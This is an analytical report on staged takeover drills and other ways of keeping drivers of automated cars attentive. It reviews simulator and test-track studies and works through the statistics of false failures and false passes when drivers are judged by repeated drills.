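Measuring a driver's response time requires a decision about what counts as a response. In the experiments that Cao and colleagues compared, the threshold for steering ranged from 0.25 to 10 degrees of wheel movement. If a driver turns the wheel steadily at 10 degrees per second, the lower threshold gives a response time almost a second shorter than the higher one. The higher threshold would also miss the gentle correction needed for a slow drift on a motorway, because turning the wheel 10 degrees at 30 m/s would accelerate a typical car sideways at 2 m/s² or more, far more than such a correction requires. With a very low threshold, the weight of a resting hand might count as a response.

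The software also needs a point from which to time the driver's response. Most experiments start timing at the takeover request, but a staged error comes without one. Lane-keeping software normally lets the car wander a little, so a driver cannot recognize a drift as an error the moment it begins. If 15 cm of wander is normal, a drift at 0.25 m/s takes 0.6 seconds to exceed it.

A rule that counts only one kind of response can fail drivers who do well. Of the 55 Volvo drivers who avoided the obstacle, six braked and the rest only steered.

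A driver who responds quickly can still respond badly. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) scored 466 simulator takeovers in which drivers had seven seconds' warning of a collision ahead. It used ten measures, including how long drivers took to look back at the road and to press a button to take control, how hard they braked at most, and how satisfied they were with their own performance.

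The researchers then tested which facts about a driver best predicted each measure, starting with characteristics such as age and driving experience. Adding situational awareness, meaning how well the driver was following the surroundings, cut the error in predicting the button press by about 9 percent but did not significantly improve predictions of steering or braking. Adding spare capacity, which is the driver's ability minus the demands of the task, improved both and cut the error for hardest braking by about 13 percent. Drivers with less spare capacity braked harder and turned the wheel further.

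Drivers rated their own capacity after each takeover, so someone who had just braked too hard may have rated themselves lower because of it. The results still suggest that quick reactions and smooth control depend on different things. A drill that records only the first touch of the wheel would therefore be a poor measure of how well the driver steers afterwards. Even with all the information combined, predictions of how long drivers took to begin steering or braking deliberately were typically off by about 1.1 seconds, which is large compared with the few seconds that a lane drift lasts.

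### Why one time limit does not fit every situation

Drivers take longer to act when they have more time before leaving the lane. The formula that Mole and colleagues fitted to steering faults implies that an average driver acts after about 0.95 seconds when two seconds are available, and after about 3.5 seconds when six are available. The simplest rule, which would fail anyone who takes longer than a fixed time, say two seconds, would pass the first response and fail the second, although the driver was paying the same attention both times.

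The time a driver needs also depends on the type of hazard. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), 38 people took over a simulated car when either a pedestrian walked into the road or a crashed vehicle blocked a lane. After their first action, drivers took an average of about 15 seconds to get clear of the pedestrian and about 8.6 seconds to get clear of the crashed vehicle. With a ten-second limit on reaching effective control, the average driver would pass only in the crashed-vehicle event.

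Azimi and colleagues also had drivers hold a conversation or do a memory task beforehand, and neither made a detectable difference to these durations. This is only weak evidence that distraction is harmless, because the simulator recorded the car's movements once a second, too rarely to pick up small delays, and the durations left out the time before the driver's first action. Drivers also rated the drives with the memory task as less mentally demanding than those with no task, so it is doubtful that the task loaded them as intended.

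An experienced human examiner would consider much of this context. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) put eight driving assessors from the Dutch licensing authority in the back of a car in real traffic jams. A hidden driver controlled the car while the assessors acted as users of conditional automation and described their thoughts aloud. The assessors could look away from the road, but they generally kept watching it, tried to work out why a takeover request had come, and thought about intervening early to keep traffic moving. The researchers concluded that an assessment should cover how well a driver anticipates conflicts as well as how they react to a request. The assessors took over by pressing buttons and never steered the car, so the study shows what experts look for but doesn't test how well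 they control a car after a takeover.

If a driver takes control just before a staged drift begins, perhaps because a lorry ahead looks unsteady, the software has no reaction time to measure and should cancel the drill without recording a failure. For other drills, the time limit should depend on the car's speed, the drift and the space available, and the company should set it by timing attentive drivers in the same drill. Steering and braking need a separate score, because a driver who reacts in time but wrenches the wheel may need practice more than a reminder to pay attention.

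### False failures and false passes

Even a well-chosen limit will fail some attentive drivers (false failures) and pass some inattentive ones (false passes).

False failures are likely when the error is small. A driver watching the car drift 20 cm towards an empty shoulder may reasonably think it does not need correcting yet. Many cars drift roughly that far within a lane, and the driver may want to see whether the software corrects itself. A bigger or faster drift would make it clearer that the driver needs to act, but would leave less room for the automatic recovery.

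This sensible patience is hard to distinguish from the misplaced trust that led to the crashes in Volvo's experiments, because in both cases the driver sees the problem and waits for the car to solve it. Waiting is harmless in a slow drift but dangerous when an obstacle is three seconds away. We can't tell from a failed drill whether a driver would wait in both situations, so the software should not label everyone who waits as inattentive. It could instead use the message after the drill to explain how early the driver should correct the car, which would make later failures stronger evidence of a problem.

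An inattentive driver can pass by luck. A driver who has been reading messages may look up just as the drift starts, or take the wheel because their exit is coming up. Drivers can also learn to spot a drill. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, trained 16 people to recognize predictable failures of the automation. The participants put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner when a failure was predictable. If drills always happen on the same empty stretch of road, a pass may show only that the driver knows the route.

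Passing a drill is also evidence only about the kind of error the car staged. Pipkorn and colleagues note that holding the wheel might help when a car suddenly steers the wrong way, even though it did not help drivers avoid the obstacle. A driver who relies on feeling the wheel move could pass every drill in which the car drifts and still hit an obstacle such as a rubbish bag.

Making the drill harder usually catches more inattentive drivers but also wrongly fails more attentive ones. These false failures annoy drivers and may also reduce their trust. De Winter, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, suggests that a driver monitoring system might cause less distrust if drivers rarely experienced what they saw as false alarms. Drivers who think a drill is unfair may likewise stop taking the result seriously.

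### How many failures are enough

Repeating the drill helps to distinguish drivers who are habitually inattentive from those who failed once by bad luck. As an invented example, suppose that one driver in ten is inattentive, and that inattentive drivers fail 40 percent of drills while attentive drivers fail 5 percent. Suppose also that drills are independent, so that failing one does not change the same driver's chance of failing the next.

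Take 1,000 drivers, of whom 100 are inattentive and 900 attentive. After one drill:

- inattentive drivers who fail: 100 × 0.40 = 40
- attentive drivers who fail: 900 × 0.05 = 45

Of the 85 drivers who fail, 40 are inattentive, so one failure raises the probability that a driver is inattentive from 10 to about 47 percent. But a car that locked out everyone who failed once would lock out 45 attentive drivers along with the 40 inattentive ones.

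After two drills in a row:

- inattentive drivers who fail both: 100 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 16
- attentive drivers who fail both: 900 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.25

The probability of inattention is now 16 ÷ 18.25, or about 88 percent. A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, because inattentive drivers pass 60 percent of the time. One pass lowers the probability only from 10 to 6.6 percent, and it takes four or five passes to cancel one failure.

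Two failures in a row are strong evidence, but most inattentive drivers would get through any given pair of drills without them. A company might instead look at twenty drills and act on three or more failures. The chance of exactly *k* failures in twenty drills, for a driver who fails each with probability *p*, is:

(number of ways to choose *k* drills from 20) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*)

An inattentive driver has a 0.004 percent chance of zero failures, a 0.05 percent chance of one and a 0.31 percent chance of two. These add up to about 0.4 percent, so the rule catches about 99.6 percent of inattentive drivers. For an attentive driver, the same three chances are 35.8, 37.7 and 18.9 percent, or about 92.5 percent in total, so the rule wrongly catches about 7.5 percent of attentive drivers.

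That sounds like a good test, but attentive drivers are nine times as common. Among the 1,000 drivers, the rule catches about 100 inattentive drivers and 68 attentive ones, so about two in five of those it catches are attentive. Requiring more failures reduces this sharply:

| Failures needed in twenty drills | Inattentive drivers caught | Attentive drivers caught | Attentive share of everyone caught |
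|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.6% | 7.5% | 41% |
| 4 | 98.4% | 1.6% | 13% |
| 5 | 94.9% | 0.3% | 2% |

A driver who fails exactly three of twenty drills is probably attentive. An attentive driver has a 6 percent chance of that score, while an inattentive driver, who would fail eight drills on average, has only a 1.2 percent chance. Once the software takes into account the 17 passes as well as the three failures, the probability of inattention is about 2 percent, lower than before the first drill.

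Waiting for more failures means it takes longer to identify an inattentive driver. With a drill every 50 miles, such a driver would reach a third failure after about 375 miles on average and a fifth after about 625. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an attentive driver will be flagged by chance. Over 100 drills a year, or five sets of twenty, an attentive driver has about a 32 percent chance of being flagged at least once under the three-failure rule and about a 1.3 percent chance under the five-failure rule.

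The results also depend on the starting assumptions. If only one driver in a hundred is inattentive, a driver who fails one drill has a 7.5 percent probability of being inattentive, and a driver who fails two in a row has a 39 percent probability. So if a scheme made most drivers attentive, a larger share of the drivers who failed would be attentive ones. If attentive drivers failed 20 percent of drills instead of 5, one failure would raise the probability of inattention from 10 percent to only 18. A failure rate that high is a realistic worry, since six of 16 Volvo drivers did not correct a drift even though reminders kept their eyes on the road.

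### When failures cluster in one evening

The assumption that drills are independent is probably wrong, because a tired driver who misses one drift is more likely to miss another an hour later.

Suppose an otherwise attentive driver is tired on one evening in ten and then fails 40 percent of drills, as often as an inattentive driver. On other evenings the failure rate is 1.1 percent, so the average is still 5 percent. The chance of failing two drills in a row on the same evening is:

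0.1 × 0.40² + 0.9 × 0.011² ≈ 1.6 percent

If the two drills were independent, 0.25 percent of attentive drivers would fail both, or 2.25 of the 900. With the dependence assumed here, about 14.5 would. If inattentive drivers fail both drills as often as before, the probability that a driver who fails both is inattentive drops from 88 percent to 52 percent.

Clustering also weakens the rules based on twenty drills. If the car stages four drills on each of five evenings, the three-failure rule wrongly fails about 14 percent of these drivers instead of 7.5 percent. The five-failure rule's false failures rise from 0.3 percent to about 2.2 percent.

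The driver who fails twice on a tired evening is supervising badly that evening, so there is good reason for the car to respond at once, but much less reason to conclude that the driver is usually inattentive. A rule for longer penalties could count no more than one failure per evening, or require failures on several different days. If the car used only the first drill of each evening, and tiredness on one evening did not affect the next, two failures in a row would again mean an 88 percent probability of inattention. These rules would take longer to detect inattentive drivers, especially those who use the automation only for a few long drives a year.

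## Evidence from handovers and prompts during a drive

Testing whether takeover drills make drivers supervise better would require staging errors for one group of drivers but not another, then comparing how well each group catches real hazards later. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Several teams have tested milder interruptions, such as handing a task back to the operator for a few minutes or asking drivers to look up or answer questions. Most used simulators, and many studied conditional rather than supervised automation.

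Handovers and prompts can affect where drivers look, whether they detect a hazard, and how well they steer and brake once they take over. A gain in one doesn't imply a gain in the others. In experiments by Victor and colleagues, for example, some of the Volvo employees watched the road and still hit an obstacle.

### Detecting failures

The most encouraging result comes from aviation. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), participants flew a simulated aircraft for three 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while automation handled the engines, and they had to notice when the automation failed. Every group was poor at noticing failures for the first 40 minutes. Some participants then did the engine task themselves for 10 minutes before the automation resumed.

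The researchers tried two ways of deciding who got the task back. The model-based version returned it to everyone halfway through the second session, however well they had been monitoring. The performance-based version returned it only to people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard. In the control groups, the automation kept the task throughout. After the 10 minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups detected significantly more automation failures.

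The 10 minutes ended about 40 minutes before the experiment did, so the researchers could have observed the benefit for at most that long. They did not test whether it would last until the next day, which matters for commuters.

For a car, the performance-based version is more attractive because it doesn't interrupt attentive drivers. Its result calls for some caution, since people selected for a bad score tend to do better the next time even without help. This problem doesn't affect the model-based group, because everyone in it got the task back.

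A bigger problem is that the participants got far more practice than brief drills would give a driver. Ten minutes of manual work is as long as 75 lane drifts of eight seconds each, which would take more than 60 hours of automated driving at one drill every 50 minutes. The participants also knew they had the engine task back, so the study did not test whether they were ready for a surprise. The nearest equivalent in a car would be switching off the automation for 10 minutes, which is closer to a long practice handover than to a staged error.

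Question prompts are a much smaller interruption. In *Boring but demanding*, a study at Old Dominion University in Virginia (Mishler and Chen, 2023), 117 students supervised a simulated partially automated drive for 45 minutes and picked out hazards. The prompts were eight questions asked at random times. One group had an extra task related to driving, another had one unrelated to driving, and a control group had no extra task.

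As the drive went on, the students responded more slowly, missed more hazards and became less able to tell hazards from harmless traffic. Their threshold for calling something a hazard also shifted. The decline in detection was smaller in the group with the unrelated task than in the other two groups.

Mishler and Chen conclude that exhaustion and disengagement both contribute to the vigilance decrement, and they suggest occasional short breaks to do something other than driving. Their conclusion supports the worry that drills would add to a driver's exhaustion. But a drill, unlike a question about traffic, shows drivers when they have just missed an error. The students never had to correct the car, so the experiment doesn't show whether that feedback would help.

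Researchers at North Carolina State University also tested prompts, in experiments published in 2025, and found that the prompts failed with deeply distracted drivers, who most need a remedy. A staged error would end with an alert if the driver did nothing, but the alert only helps if the driver responds to it.

### Taking over

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied a closer counterpart to a practice handover, comparing two ways of returning control to drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. They analysed data from 37 experienced drivers, each of whom made three 88 km motorway trips with conditional automation. On one trip, the automation switched off every six minutes. On another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for at least 10 seconds. Each time, the driver had to steer and control the speed for a minute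 before the automation came back on. On the third trip, the automation stayed on until a lane closure near the end.

However they regained control, drivers took about 10 seconds to start steering properly. They then made a burst of corrections, and their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. That is a rough minimum length for a practice handover, because if the car takes control back after 15 seconds, the driver has practised only the unsteady steering.

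After the regular handovers, drivers looked more steadily at the road ahead and made more of the small steering corrections that keep a car in its lane. Their lane position also varied less, although that difference was not statistically significant. Merat and colleagues attribute the better control to drivers expecting the switch. But a driver who has just looked away for 10 seconds is also less ready to take over, so the comparison can't separate the effects of predictability and distraction.

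The researchers statistically compared only the first handover of each trip, and they did not report whether regular handovers helped drivers deal with the lane closure at the end. The experiment therefore shows how people regain control, but not whether they get better at it with practice. Merat and colleagues consider it impractical to keep drivers involved by regularly disengaging the automation. On their schedule, a driver would spend about one minute in seven driving by hand.

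Some evidence on repeated practice comes from work with BMW. In *Keeping the driver in the loop through semi-automated or manual lane changes*, Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues (2021) describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which the car handed control to the driver four times during a 13-minute ride. These drivers reacted faster and steered less sharply in a later emergency, but the effect was statistically significant only when the experimenters had made drivers keep their eyes on the road.

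That condition matches supervised automation better than conditional automation. It suggests that practice handovers might sharpen the reactions of a driver who already supervises well, but there is less reason to expect them to help a driver who is looking at a phone.

The researchers worried that frequent takeover requests would annoy drivers and teach them to ignore alarms, so their next experiment involved drivers in ordinary lane changes instead. They analysed data from 85 BMW employees, none of whom worked on vehicle automation, in a moving simulator. Each person took three rides with conditional automation. Each ride lasted about 12.5 minutes and included four lane changes, and drivers could answer trivia questions on a screen in between.

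On one ride, the car changed lanes by itself. On another, the driver put both hands on the wheel, pressed the indicator and supervised while the car steered across. On the remaining ride, the driver switched off the automation and changed lanes by hand. Every ride ended with the same emergency, in which the vehicle ahead braked hard and the car issued an urgent takeover request 4.7 seconds before it would have hit it. The table gives the average results. Its first two rows cover drivers who braked, and the third covers those who steered around the vehicle.

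| Measure in the emergency | Car had changed lanes | Driver had supervised lane changes | Driver had steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until first braking | 1.81 s | 1.94 s | 1.66 s |
| Time until hardest braking | 2.96 s | 2.64 s | 2.49 s |
| Variation in steering angle | 14.1° | 9.7° | 10.0° |
| Smallest time to collision | 2.36 s | 2.44 s | 2.64 s |

Drivers who had taken part in the lane changes reached their hardest braking sooner and steered more smoothly, but they did not start braking sooner overall. Those who had supervised the lane changes started braking later than those who had steered, and Dillmann and colleagues think they may have been unsure what the car would do. The smallest time to collision did not differ significantly between the three rides, so better control did not measurably keep drivers further from a crash.

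The emergency was also hardly a surprise, because every driver met it once in practice and then at the end of each ride. The researchers discarded 29 of 255 rides because the simulated traffic did not behave as intended. The lane changes made sense only when there was a slow vehicle to overtake or an exit to take.

The driver had a reason to make those lane changes, so they were not takeover drills. They suggest a different remedy, leaving part of the driving to the person. This avoids false alarms and the risk of a deliberate mistake, but it gives up some of the convenience people pay for and doesn't test whether the driver would notice an error.

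A car can also warn a driver that a takeover may be coming. In *Beyond mere take-over requests*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this in a simulator in Munich and analysed data from 38 of 41 participants. Participants played games on a tablet while the car drove through towns with conditional automation. Each of the two main drives had five zebra crossings, and pedestrians stepped out at two of them.

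On one drive, 12 seconds before every crossing, the car asked the driver to monitor the road. If pedestrians appeared, it issued a takeover request seven seconds later, which left five seconds to avoid them. On the other drive, the car issued only the takeover request. Drivers were looking at the road when the takeover request came in 61 of 68 cases with the earlier prompt, compared with 15 of 67 without it. With the prompt, they also braked 0.44 seconds sooner, and their smallest time to collision was 0.27 seconds longer. The researchers calculated that braking hard for another 0.44 seconds cuts speed by a further 13 km/h.

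The prompts caused almost no needless interventions. Drivers braked in one of the 114 cases where a crossing had no pedestrians. But drivers could see the crossing and the reason for the prompt, since pedestrians often do appear at zebra crossings. An empty motorway gives drivers no similar reason for a practice handover.

The drives in both experiments were short, lasting around 14 minutes in Munich and about 12.5 minutes in the BMW study. Mahajan, Large and colleagues, in *Exploring the benefits of conversing with a digital voice assistant*, cite several studies in which drivers became noticeably fatigued after about 15 to 20 minutes of automated driving. The two experiments therefore provide little evidence about a driver two hours into a motorway trip.

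### Where drivers look

The Munich prompts worked while they were active but did not create a lasting habit of watching the road. Between crossings, drivers looked at the road about 18 percent of the time when the car gave monitoring requests and 16 percent when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is arguably what a designer wants in conditional automation, because the driver can relax until the car asks for attention. In a supervised car, a prompt with no lasting effect would have to come almost constantly.

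Involving drivers in lane changes had a longer effect. In Dillmann and colleagues' experiment, drivers spent 62 percent of the time between lane changes looking at the quiz when the car did everything, and 55 to 56 percent when they took part. The share of time they spent looking at the road and mirrors rose from about 10 to 14 percent. Even the more involved drivers spent most of that time looking away from the road. They were allowed to, but this would be dangerous in a supervised car.

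The only comparable figures from a real car come from DEKRA's test track, where 49 people rode for 40 minutes in a car controlled by a hidden driver. They could read or answer emails. Before anything went wrong, they spent about 35 percent of the time watching the traffic and the instruments needed for driving. This rose to about 44 percent after a takeover request with no apparent cause, and to 54 percent after the car later drifted without warning.

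The increase was about the same whether the request had no apparent cause or came with a message about a faulty sensor. This is relevant to practice handovers because a request that traffic does not require seems to make people watch more even if the car gives no reason. The drift result comes closest to direct evidence that a staged error in a real car increases attention.

This evidence is still weak because everyone received some kind of request before the drift, leaving no uninterrupted group for comparison. The researchers averaged gaze over ten-minute periods, which does not show how long the effect would last. A supervised driver also has much less room to improve, since the Volvo drivers who received attention reminders were already watching the road almost all the time shortly before the obstacle.

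Talking to drivers about the traffic can redirect their gaze as well. Mahajan and colleagues had 24 people make two trips in a simulator at the University of Nottingham, one with a digital voice assistant that commented on the traffic and the road, and one without. With the assistant, drivers checked the road, traffic signals and objects beside the road more often before a takeover request near the end of the trip. They reported feeling more alert but working harder. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the assistant made a timely takeover 39 percent more likely.

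This result seems to conflict with the Old Dominion study, where only a task unrelated to driving reduced the decline, possibly because the two experiments measured different things. In Nottingham the car told drivers when to act, so the test was how quickly they could get ready. The Old Dominion students had to find the hazards themselves over a longer period. A comment about the traffic may help drivers respond to a request to take over, but not help them notice an error when the car gives no warning.

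Drivers can also learn to look at the road just to keep the automation on. The Leeds car switched off its automation after 10 seconds of inattention, in effect imposing a one-minute penalty. By the third time this happened, about half of the drivers had learned to keep their heads and eyes pointed forwards, and only one driver lost the automation all nine times possible in the single trip. The drivers who adapted had learned what the eye tracker required, but Merat and colleagues did not test whether they had become any better at noticing trouble.

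### When no warning comes

Lu and colleagues also tested what happens when the takeover request fails to come, in a final drive that they analysed separately. The car again asked drivers to monitor the road as it approached a crossing, and pedestrians again stepped out.

Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians. All three had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and said afterwards that they had relied on the takeover request. The other drivers took 2.37 seconds on average to brake, compared with 1.82 seconds the last time a request had come. Their smallest time to collision fell from 2.91 to 1.98 seconds. Practice should have made them faster, because this was their fifth encounter with pedestrians at a crossing.

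The researchers had told all the drivers that the car would issue a request only if it detected the danger. On the earlier drives, though, the car had issued a request for every pedestrian, and Lu and colleagues suggest that drivers had learned to respond to the request instead of the pedestrian.

A serious objection to practice handovers and "intervene now" messages in supervised cars is that drivers may learn to wait for a signal if every drill begins with one. A staged error would not teach them to wait.

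Prompts can help even without a takeover request, if drivers know that none is coming. Lu and colleagues describe a simulator study by Beller, Heesen and Vollrath in which the car displayed a symbol when it was uncertain, for instance because the vehicle ahead was straddling two lanes. The symbol showed drivers where to direct their attention, but they had to decide whether to act. When the automation failed, they intervened with more time to spare than drivers without the symbol.

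DEKRA's test drivers did far worse than Lu's when the car gave no warning. The car first clearly asked them to take over, and they were ready with their hands on the wheel after 5.1 seconds on average, although four never tried. A few minutes later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without warning, and nobody took control safely and in time. Six people took over late but just managed to keep the car from leaving its lane completely, and 40 reacted too late or not at all.

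The earlier request made people watch the road more but did not prepare them to catch a silent error. It may have helped a little, but the study can't show this because everyone who faced the drift had already had a request. The participants were also reading or writing when the car drifted, so their failure rate suggests how drivers would do if they treated a supervised car as driverless. It is little guide to how drivers would do if they were trying to supervise.

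An earlier study by the same partners included drivers with less to distract them. It involved 36 people and several critical situations on the same test track, according to innovations-report's *Automated driving*. TU Dresden (2022) reports that without a takeover warning, 58 to 89 percent of takeovers failed in the experimental group, depending on the situation, compared with 24 to 61 percent in the control group. The university's psychologists attribute the difference to secondary activities, but stress that drivers who monitor the car will not necessarily take over correctly either.

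In those figures, about a quarter or more of takeovers failed even among people without a secondary activity, which adds to the worry about false failures.

The Volvo experiments allow a rough check on whether a single drift protects drivers later. The 16 drivers whose car drifted halfway through later crashed about as often (31 percent) as the 60 classroom-trained drivers in the other experiment without automatic braking (27 percent). The groups are not properly comparable, because training may have helped the 60 as much as the drift helped the 16, but there is no sign that one drift did much good. The researchers did not intend the drift as training, and a drift followed by an explanation, or repeated over several weeks, might work better.

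### Stress, trust and acceptance

A company considering drills would want to know whether they upset drivers. DEKRA measured heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to change under stress. It differed only marginally between people who received an unexplained takeover request and those who received an explained one. This suggests that unexplained requests are no more stressful than explained ones, but not that either kind is free of stress.

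The silent drift had no major effect on heart rate variability either, but most people noticed it very late or not at all and so did not experience it as dangerous. A driver who looks up to find the car halfway across a line might well be frightened, but the experiment had too few such drivers to tell.

Interruptions can make driving worse. Mahajan and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to keep drivers alert with 30-second phone conversations about their experience of a traffic collision. The conversations distressed the drivers, who drove less well after taking over. A drill that scares drivers could have a similar effect in the minutes afterward, when they still have to supervise the car.

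Trust in the car's reliability fell during DEKRA's test drive, and it did not fall significantly further in the group that received the unexplained request. Lower trust could be useful, since the Volvo drivers who crashed had trusted the car far more than those who avoided the obstacle. But trust should match the car's abilities, and none of these measurements can show whether it fell to that level.

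Drivers' opinions of an interruption depended on how it helped them. In Munich, 31 of 38 drivers preferred the car that prompted them to monitor before a possible takeover. They rated its workload lower, at 21 out of 100 compared with 27, and trusted it more. The BMW employees were less keen to do work that the car could do. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated their satisfaction at 1.26 when the car changed lanes by itself, 0.82 when they supervised it and 0.48 when they had to steer. These ratings may be inflated because the employees were judging their employer's product.

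A takeover drill is more like the unpopular lane changes than the popular prompts, because it requires work from the driver without helping them through a real hazard. It also involves a deliberate mistake and possibly a penalty, neither of which these drivers faced.

Lu and colleagues cite a study in which drivers began to disregard warnings that often required no response. This did not happen in their own experiment, even though most of the monitoring requests led to nothing, but they caution that it might if people used the system for longer on real roads.

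## Evidence from driver training and other monitoring jobs

Drivers could also experience the car's failures in a simulator or on a closed road before their first real trip. They can learn the movements of a takeover, such as which button to press and how far to turn the wheel, and the system's limits, for instance that it may not brake for a stationary obstacle. But a driver who has mastered both can still be looking at a phone when the car makes a mistake, so evidence that training improves skill or knowledge is not evidence that it keeps drivers attentive.

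Most research on drivers concerns the movements involved in taking over, because response times are easy to measure. Some of the most useful evidence on knowledge and attention comes from people who supervise industrial processes, screen luggage or test driverless cars.

### Practising the movements

*Light Virtual Reality Systems for the Training of Conditionally Automated Vehicle Drivers* (Sportillo, Paljic and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways of preparing 60 people to use conditional automation. Everyone first watched a short video about the car's main functions. One group then read an eight-slide user manual. Another practised in a simulator with a real car seat, steering wheel and pedals, and the third wore a virtual reality headset and steered with a gaming wheel. A voice assistant talked both practice groups through manual driving, automated driving and a takeover request on a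 straight, empty road.

Everyone then took a test drive in a more realistic simulator, in which the car gave ten seconds' notice to take over. The slide group took 5.15 seconds on average to regain control, compared with 3.17 seconds for the simulator group and 3.16 for the headset group. At 30 m/s, a car covers about 60 m in those two extra seconds. The headset worked as well as the simulator and is portable enough to use in a car dealership, which was the main interest of the researchers, three of whom worked for the carmaker PSA.

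The comparison is slightly biased against the manual, because the slide group had not practised a takeover before the test. Everyone in that group still responded, with almost five seconds to spare on average. Sportillo and colleagues report how quickly drivers took over but not how well they steered afterwards. They also report no later retest, so the advantage may have shrunk by the time a new owner gets a real takeover request weeks after training.

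People may get faster at taking over after doing it just once. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. When people took over twice in the same experiment, they were about one second faster the second time. The table lists this effect with others that Zhang and colleagues calculated by comparing conditions within the same study.

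| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 s faster |
| Driver can anticipate the takeover request | 0.54 s faster |
| Car issues a takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| Driver is doing a visual task without holding a device | 0.29 s slower |
| Driver has eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Driver is holding a device | 1.33 s slower |

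A previous takeover shortens takeover time almost as much as putting down a phone. But part of the gain may come from expecting another takeover rather than from skill. Being able to anticipate a request saved about half a second, which would be about half the effect of experience. That estimate rests on five or fewer studies, and the two effects come from different sets of experiments, so the split is only a rough guess. The distinction matters because a driver may remember for months which button to press, but is unlikely to expect a takeover on every uneventful commute.

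A faster takeover is also not necessarily better, since drivers with time to spare may use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seating position. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that engineers should not treat a low average takeover time as a goal in itself. They favor preparing drivers and developing longer-range sensors over designing new kinds of takeover request.

Their review has less evidence on supervised automation. Only 62 of the 520 average times came from Level 2 driving, and 34 from events without a takeover request. The researchers left out experiments that required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, as many supervised cars do. Nearly all the studies used simulators. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded, although they are the most important people for a takeover drill to find.

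This evidence supports announced practice before any unannounced drill. A new owner who has taken over once or twice on an empty road will probably be quicker the next time, at least if it comes soon. Zhang and colleagues compared the first takeover with the second, so their figure does not show how much a tenth or a hundredth would help.

### Learning what the system cannot do

Telling drivers about the system's limits had disappointing results in both the Japanese simulator experiment and Volvo's classroom training. Drivers may learn more from experiencing a failure than from hearing about one.

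Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology, tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's cabin air supply, which ran by itself but sometimes developed faults such as a leak or a blocked valve. An automated aid raised an alarm when it detected a fault, named the cause and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid's work by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each visible for only ten seconds. They also had two minor tasks to keep them busy.

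Each of the 24 students spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. In a second session they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned them all that it could fail. The aid worked perfectly through ten practice faults for half of the students. For the other half it missed two of the ten, and an experimenter told the students after each practice period how well they had detected the faults.

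The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. It gave correct alarms for the next two, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. The table shows how often students made each mistake, based on the 23 whose results the researchers kept.

| Mistake by the student | Warned only | Warned and met two misses in training |
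|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The first row is the best evidence that experiencing failures in training makes people better supervisors. Students who had experienced misses in training also checked the instruments more often when nothing seemed wrong, at about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14. The groups were tiny, but a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

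By the second miss, the two groups did about equally well. One real failure had apparently taught the untrained students what the others had learned in training. That first failure is harmless in a spacecraft simulation, but in a car it could cause a crash. This is a good argument for staging each driver's first silent error, even if later drills teach little more.

As the bottom row shows, students who had learned that the aid could miss a fault still trusted it to explain the faults it found. In an earlier experiment, members of the same group exposed trainees to wrong diagnoses instead. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the instruments more closely when the aid was silent. People seem to learn which part of a system failed rather than that the whole system is fallible.

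This suggests that a car that stages only lane drifts may teach drivers to guard only against lane drifts. They could still trust it to brake for a stationary vehicle, which is the mistake that led to the crashes in Volvo's experiments. Nobody can safely stage a failure to brake for a real obstacle on a public road, so a simulator or a closed track with an inflatable car would be a better place to teach drivers that the car may not brake.

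The benefit of experiencing a failure can last at least a couple of hours. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes a similar simulation with 88 students, who had all practised for a day and passed a skills test. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave all the students either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure followed the final wrong diagnosis (20 percent), compared with two of the 44 who had (5 percent).

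Students' trust fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly over the next ten correct diagnoses. In the two-hour groups, it never reached the level of students who had not yet seen a failure. Students who had seen a failure also checked more of the relevant information throughout, 97 percent compared with 92 percent. The researchers expected a longer run of correct diagnoses to make students more careless, but found no significant effect. Two hours may be too short to show how thousands of faultless miles affect a car owner.

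Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information they needed to reject it. Four of these five seemed to have looked without taking in what they saw, and the fifth had apparently noticed the contradiction but trusted the aid anyway. They resemble the Volvo drivers who watched the road and still hit the obstacle. If training makes people check more often, a camera can detect the change, but they may be checking out of habit, with little thought.

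All these tests came within hours of the training, but a later experiment with a similar process-control task tested people a week afterwards. Its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours with an aid that either worked perfectly, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. In the three-hour test, those who had trained with missed faults were very prone to follow the aid when its diagnosis was wrong. So a week later, practice with one kind of failure still didn't prepare people for another, and it may even encourage misplaced trust when the aid fails in a different way.

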